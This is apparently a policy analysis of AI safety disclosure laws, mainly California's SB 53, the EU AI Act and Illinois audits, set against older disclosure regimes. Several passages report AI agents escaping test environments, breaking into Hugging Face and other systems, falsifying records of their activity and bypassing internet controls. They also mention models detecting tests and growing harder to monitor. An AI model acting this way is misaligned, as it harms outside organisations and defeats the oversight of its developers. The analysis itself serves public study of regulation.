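This should have been one of the easier alleged violations to investigate. OpenAI had rated the model as High itself, the framework was public, and a watchdog compared the two within days. Readers of slavery statements seldom had a promise precise enough to check. But the dispute soon turned to whether one condition or two had to apply, and OpenAI, which wrote the disputed sentence, also ran the tests used to decide whether the condition was met. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little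 of companies, which write their own plans, can change them, and need only follow them and be honest about them.

### An attack below California's reporting threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached five customer datasets, and there were no known injuries.

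California's Office of Emergency Services receives critical safety incident reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The law recognises four kinds of incident, and the table compares the attack with each.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals or interferes with a model's weights, and this causes death or injury | No, because no injuries came to light |
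| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, because the known damage was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No; OpenAI lost control, but no injuries came to light |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

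The law's exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation measured hacking ability. The outside investigators found that agents had falsified records of some of their activity, and a lawyer could argue that this was deception outside the excluded kind of test. The state would then have to decide whether the episode showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and experts could reasonably disagree about that.

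The Office told Mission Local that legislators had not meant SB 53 to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. The reporting duty was therefore aimed mainly at disasters that had not happened yet. It resembles a rule that makes airlines report crashes but not near misses, which are more common and show what needs fixing before anyone dies.

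The public learned of the attack from the companies. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to one of its own tests several days later. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their systems had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations. SB 53 did not cover those incidents either, according to Mission Local. Developers that have disclosed nothing may have had no such incidents or may have chosen not to disclose them.

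A lower threshold alone would not have informed the public, because the Office will publish only anonymised totals. If the first total, due in 2027, is zero, readers won't be able to tell whether 2026 was a safe year or whether the definition excluded every incident that occurred.

OpenAI's leaders have since called for California to strengthen SB 53. They had opposed SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed. The change may be sincere, but it is also in the company's interest, because a wider reporting duty would apply to competitors that have stayed silent.

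Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible, since it would have given the state more ways to intervene, but nobody can test how officials would have applied a law that never took effect. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 allows for updates as threats change. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, said they did not regret doing so, and Khanna argued that the federal government should regulate AI training instead.

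### California sued under older laws

Because SB 53 produced no incident report, officials had to ask OpenAI for information in other ways. In August, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September. The state was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry was complying with California law (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

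On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued. The heading of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which deals with harm to rights that the public shares. It does not cite SB 53, which could still be relevant because breaking another statute may also count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

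Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

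No court has ruled on these allegations. In a report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. It also said the July attack had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data, since Hugging Face's customers were affected.

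OpenAI's new safeguards are a change in conduct, but they followed an attack that the victim had detected, so they can't be credited to the framework or to any report that SB 53 required. The figure of more than 80 incidents doesn't measure the law's effect on harm either, because there is no comparable count from before 2026 and the models have become much more capable since then.

The older laws may suit this case better than SB 53. SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk, so the state would first have to show that OpenAI's assurances about its test environment concerned that kind of risk. The Unfair Competition Law has no such requirement. It also lets the state seek a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with court orders, restitution and the surrender of profits.

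That penalty is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The judge could count violations differently, for example by counting each misleading statement. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalty.

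Four nonprofit groups brought a wider case. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, they accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of developing systems the companies can't control. Besides the Hugging Face attack, the groups list unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the police in Philadelphia. They seek a court order against the companies, but not damages.

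Much of their evidence comes from the companies. They quote Anthropic's draft share prospectus, in which the company warns investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. French judges likewise used TotalEnergies' own reports against it. The French case shows why a developer's lawyers might advise it to publish less about risk, although securities law would make it hard to omit a major danger from a prospectus.

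### The EU's first four months of enforcement

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer, including for an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request. Bonta, by contrast, is complaining to a court about OpenAI's answers.

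The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The requests went to more than 30 developers, mainly ones not already in informal talks with the Office, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Commission didn't say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them.

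Within weeks, the EU's incident rule had produced a kind of report that California's had not. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident in which its agents misused an outside wiki. EU law requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", even if nobody was hurt. But the Commission would not say when it had received the report, and Cornelißen cites press coverage that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that developers had to set out precisely what they would do.

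Regnier went further on 11 September, telling journalists that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the autumn the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU, and how they had changed their risk assessments and security in response. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

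These questions are more specific than anything SB 53 makes developers publish, and the regulator asking them has a right to the answers. But the public can't read the replies, so outsiders will have to judge the EU's approach mostly by what the Commission does next.

The EU has limited capacity to enforce the AI Act. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners and researchers noted that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results.

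The AI Act may also fail to cover models that escape from a testing environment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question, and lawyers disagree about the answer, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Act exempts much of the research and testing that companies do before they put a model on the market, and at least one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. The Commission could argue that the exemption shouldn't protect a test that damages other people's systems.

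On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations before the end of the month. Even if it does, any fine might take much longer. Before ordering a company to change anything, the Commission normally holds talks in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

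## Which lessons carry over to AI developers, and which do not?

A lesson from an older disclosure regime carries over to AI only if its cause is also present there. Manufacturers often couldn't trace their metals because the metals had passed through several suppliers. An AI developer doesn't have that excuse for its own safety tests. But it can write a vague disclosure as easily as a clothing company can, so the lesson about vagueness does carry over.

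### Filing is easy to check but shows little

Well-known British companies published slavery statements without any enforcement, probably because a missing statement is easy to notice and a thin one takes little effort to write. Both reasons apply even more strongly to AI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53's framework duty covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That count is rough, since Brookings also thought no model had crossed the computing threshold, which Epoch AI's estimates contradict, but the group is small enough that a journalist could look for every framework in a morning.

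We can therefore safely expect nearly all developers to file, but this would be weak evidence that the law works. The small number of companies also makes the law's effects harder to study. Researchers credited disclosure with lower emissions and fewer mine injuries after comparing many sites that were covered with many that were not. Here there are only eight developers and no similar group outside the law, so researchers could mistake the effect of one cautious chief executive for an effect of the law.

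### Why the frameworks are likely to stay vague

Reports under earlier disclosure laws tended to be vague when the law set no standard of quality, specific claims carried legal risk, and readers couldn't punish boilerplate. All three conditions apply to AI frameworks. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* describes what SB 53 produces as "disclosure of intentions". The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that many frameworks don't link a model's abilities to their likely real-world effects, so readers have to infer from a company's response to those abilities how much risk it accepts.

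Requiring a disclosure can make it less informative. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) cites research on American companies' warnings to investors about hacking. Companies that gave these warnings used to be more likely than others to be breached later. That link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include the warning whatever their risk of being hacked.

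Allmendinger and colleagues also compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved. In half the cases, the company had never disclosed that type of risk. Filings covered the risk type in 67% of system failures but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. This is partly because securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors. SB 53 covers deaths and damage to anyone, so frameworks should at least address a subject that securities filings tend to miss.

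Frameworks also differ from most older reports in describing what a company will do rather than what it did last year. A reader can compare a promise with what the company then does, as the Midas Project did when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Australian companies also made promises in their slavery statements, but unlike AI developers under SB 53, they faced no penalty for breaking them.

### Enforcement: few companies, but also few experts

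*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes American food labels as a useful warning for AI. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008, the agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

The food regulators handled hundreds of thousands of claims, whereas California has only a handful of frameworks to read, so volume is a poor excuse for weak enforcement. A lack of expertise is a more serious problem. The food agencies employ many scientists and still abandoned random checks, while Shen and colleagues think government agencies have few AI experts, if any. Vitamins are also much easier to measure than a model's ability to help someone build a weapon.

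Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) considers the lack of a private right to sue a bigger weakness of SB 53 than the size of its penalty. The French vigilance cases support that view, since unions and campaigners brought them without waiting for a regulator. Californians may have a partial substitute. In IAPP's *With SB 53 California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, the commentator Li suggests that consumers could use developers' disclosures as evidence in lawsuits over unfair or deceptive practices.

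That possibility also gives developers a reason to disclose less. Shen and colleagues point out that developers who list their training data may invite copyright claims. A developer might rationally accept the smaller penalty for not listing the data. The same reasoning could apply to a safety incident if a report to the state would help a victim sue for far more than $1 million.

### Developers know the facts but lack good measures

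Disclosure changed conduct most clearly when companies had to publish a figure that they controlled and outsiders could check, such as safety citations or tonnes of carbon. AI developers have that control, so they should rarely need to answer "unable to determine".

AI developers don't yet have a good unit of measurement comparable to the tonne. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, notes that the field lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. It also cites evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested, which could make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) adds that evaluation methods go out of date within months.

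The speed of AI development has mixed effects on disclosure. Developers must report on each new frontier model, so information can arrive while it still matters, whereas a modern slavery statement covers the previous year. But a developer may change its tests between models, and then readers can't compare the results as they can compare a company's emissions in 2013 and 2014, which are reported in the same unit.

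Outcomes are harder still to measure, because AI catastrophes are rare, whereas mine safety researchers could use injuries, which happen every year. Suppose the true chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and a law cuts it to 0.5%. The chance of a decade with no catastrophe would be about 90% without the law and 95% with it, so such a decade would provide almost no evidence about whether the law worked.

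The closest substitute is a count of near misses, such as agents escaping a test environment, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to report most of these.

### Employees as readers

Almost nobody who read a British modern slavery statement had seen the factories it described. But at an AI company, the people who ran the safety tests can tell from the framework whether the company followed it. Anthropic argues that a ban on lying about compliance helps these employees because it makes such a lie a clear legal violation, so existing whistleblower protections apply to those who report it.

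SB 53 includes such a ban and an anonymous channel for employees' reports. The attorney general must also publish anonymised summaries of what whistleblowers disclose, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. No older regime covered here relied so directly on insiders.

Late amendments to the bill weakened this advantage by narrowing who qualifies for protection (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). A contractor who tests a model's defences may know as much as an employee but have less protection. Employees who own shares may also have a financial reason to stay quiet.

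### Auditors would depend on very few clients

Gujarat's auditors were lenient with factories that could hire someone else the next year. AI auditors may depend even more on their clients, because an auditor who lost one factory could look for work at hundreds of others, while one who upset a leading AI developer might have only seven other potential clients.

The pool of experts is small as well. *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), lists one writer who has since joined Anthropic, an adviser who has joined OpenAI and another writer who now works for California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves show how easily the same people could end up setting, checking and following the rules, though they don't mean the advice was biased.

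Trade groups opposed Illinois's audit requirement because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the auditor only has to check whether a company follows its own framework. This narrow scope makes the audit feasible but limits its value, because the auditor can't fail a company for lacking a safeguard that its framework doesn't promise.

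Illinois developers must publish a summary and a redacted version of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Publication may offset some of the pressure on auditors.

### Rollback could take the form of a weak federal law

Companies objected to climate and sustainability reporting mainly because of its cost. That argument is weaker against AI frameworks, because the companies covered are rich and most were already writing frameworks. The industry is also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it.

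Outright repeal therefore seems less likely than replacement. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", under which Congress would write the state laws into federal law and then stop states from going further (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). This would extend the duties to the whole country, but it could also make them harder to change. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, notes that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can easily amend SB 53, whereas Congress may take years to update a law even when most members agree it needs updating.

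Tobacco regulation is a precedent. Bommasani and colleagues describe how cigarette companies lobbied for a one-line warning on packets that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The requirement began in 1966, and weak federal rules then blocked stronger state efforts. The companies also fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every packet.

### What does it cost to break a promise?

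Suppose a developer has promised to finish a safety test before every release, and the test on its next model needs another month. Waiting would cost $30 million in profit, because some customers would sign with a competitor. If the developer releases on time anyway, there is a 20% chance that the state proves a violation and wins the maximum penalty of $1 million. Apart from the maximum penalty, these figures are invented.

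The expected penalty is 20% of $1 million, or $200,000, so breaking the promise saves the developer $29.8 million on average. Even a certain penalty wouldn't change the decision, because $1 million is far less than the $30 million cost of waiting. At a 20% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed $150 million before waiting became cheaper.

A developer that breaks a commitment may also lose customers, staff or government contracts. The table shows how large the total loss, including the penalty, would have to be to make waiting cheaper.

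| Chance that the breach is exposed and punished | Total loss needed to make waiting cheaper |
|---|---|
| 20% | More than $150 million |
| 50% | More than $60 million |
| 80% | More than $37.5 million |

Suppose the developer would also lose a contract worth $100 million in profit, for a total loss of $101 million. The expected loss is about $20 million at a 20% chance of exposure, so releasing still pays. It rises to about $50 million if the chance is 50%, which makes waiting cheaper. An audit could therefore change the decision by raising the chance of exposure, even if the penalty stayed the same.

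The ban on false statements works in a similar way. When a large developer releases a model, its transparency report must include the steps it took to follow its framework. A developer that skipped a test its framework required must either disclose this or mislead the public. Each false statement adds a penalty of at most $1 million, but it also gives employees a clear violation to report. If investors relied on the statement, securities law could cost the company far more, as it did Vale.

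Because the penalty is small, a developer willing to break its promise has almost no financial reason to weaken that promise beforehand. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that keeping the promise would delay a release by a month. A developer that would break the promise and risk the penalty expects to lose 10% of $200,000, or $20,000 a year.

If audits and contracts make waiting cheaper than breaking the promise, the promise costs the developer 10% of $30 million, or $3 million a year. The developer could avoid that cost by writing "may" instead of "will". Stronger enforcement therefore makes developers more likely to keep their promises but also gives them more reason not to make them. A firm promise would still be worth making if it won the developer more than $3 million a year in extra business. Legislators could also set a minimum standard that a company couldn't escape by rewriting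 its framework.

The result also changes if keeping a promise costs less than $200,000, because the penalty alone is then enough to motivate compliance. Publishing a framework or filing an incident report that nobody could use in a lawsuit probably costs less than that, but delaying a major model probably costs more. SB 53's penalty is therefore best suited to producing paperwork, which older disclosure laws also produced more reliably than changes in conduct.

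This calculation assumes that a company cares only about money. Some executives may keep a promise because they believe in it, and others may fear a court case far more than the penalty.

### The case for learning from precedent

Bommasani and colleagues chose tobacco and oil because companies in both industries knew more about the dangers than they told the public. Tobacco companies publicly stressed doubt about the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed them. Exxon's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company called such projections speculative. AI developers likewise know more about their models than anyone else does. Bommasani and colleagues don't assume that these developers share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and they note that many AI developers have called for transparency.

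These cases are good evidence that governments should not leave disclosure to companies, but weaker evidence that a disclosure law works, because the main problem was what the companies hid. Bommasani and colleagues write that "Transparency alone is insufficient" and call for independent checks. They think verified disclosure could start a "race to the top" in which careful developers gain an advantage. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the opposite risk, in which one developer weakens its standards and competitors have a reason to follow. Without verification, the second outcome seems more likely, because customers can't tell which developers are safer and so can't reward them.

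*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses climate reporting as its model. The study covered 200 of the world's largest listed companies and estimated that 62% of the top 1,000 publicly acknowledged no AI risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The sample included only 15 such developers and left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed.

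Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on the same core risks, and that companies in vulnerable industries or with particular roles in AI cover extra subjects. Companies would also have to say which safeguard addresses which risk. Like the table ESMA suggested for sustainability reports, this would make gaps easier to see.

Their history of climate reporting is less convincing. They say voluntary reports led to a common framework and then to laws that changed companies' behaviour. Their evidence that the laws changed behaviour is the 8% fall in British emissions, but that fall followed a 2013 rule, introduced four years before the Task Force published its framework. Because that rule required companies to report only a figure, it is a good precedent for reporting measurable facts about AI but a poor one for describing how a company approaches risk.

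Ziosi and colleagues make the strongest case for SB 53. Legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait, but disclosure gives them evidence for better rules later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, even a weak framework is useful if it shows legislators what to fix. American regulators used toxic emissions reports in a similar way, although most home buyers ignored them.

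### The case against relying on disclosure

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps that can defeat a transparency law: the required information may not serve the law's purpose, its accuracy may go unchecked, and accurate information may still change nothing. Sesame labeling shows how companies can respond unhelpfully. After the United States required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies faced less risk from reporting too much than too little. An AI developer could similarly protect itself by listing every conceivable danger without saying which ones worry it.

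Part of their paper doesn't apply to safety frameworks because it is about training data. For example, they argue that shoppers can't avoid models trained on copyrighted work if all good models use it. Preventing catastrophes depends less on shoppers, since regulators, insurers and large customers can also put pressure on developers. But their point about the lack of verification applies fully to safety frameworks.

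Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 would be inadequate as a national standard. California has no systematic way to check compliance, so it must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A developer could lawfully write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk, or drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new version of its framework. If a developer found a serious danger in a model already in use, SB 53 itself wouldn't require the developer to reduce it.

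That last point is the strongest objection because better reporting can't fix it. A law that only gathers evidence is reasonable if someone can act on the evidence in time. Federal law didn't require seat belts in new cars until nine years after Volvo introduced the modern belt. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that with AI there is only a fraction of that time to act.

Supporters and critics of disclosure disagree less than they may appear to. The paper on the three gaps has ten authors, five of whom also worked on the California report, and both documents call for independent verification. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Supporters and critics disagree mainly about whether legislators will build on the law or treat it as sufficient.
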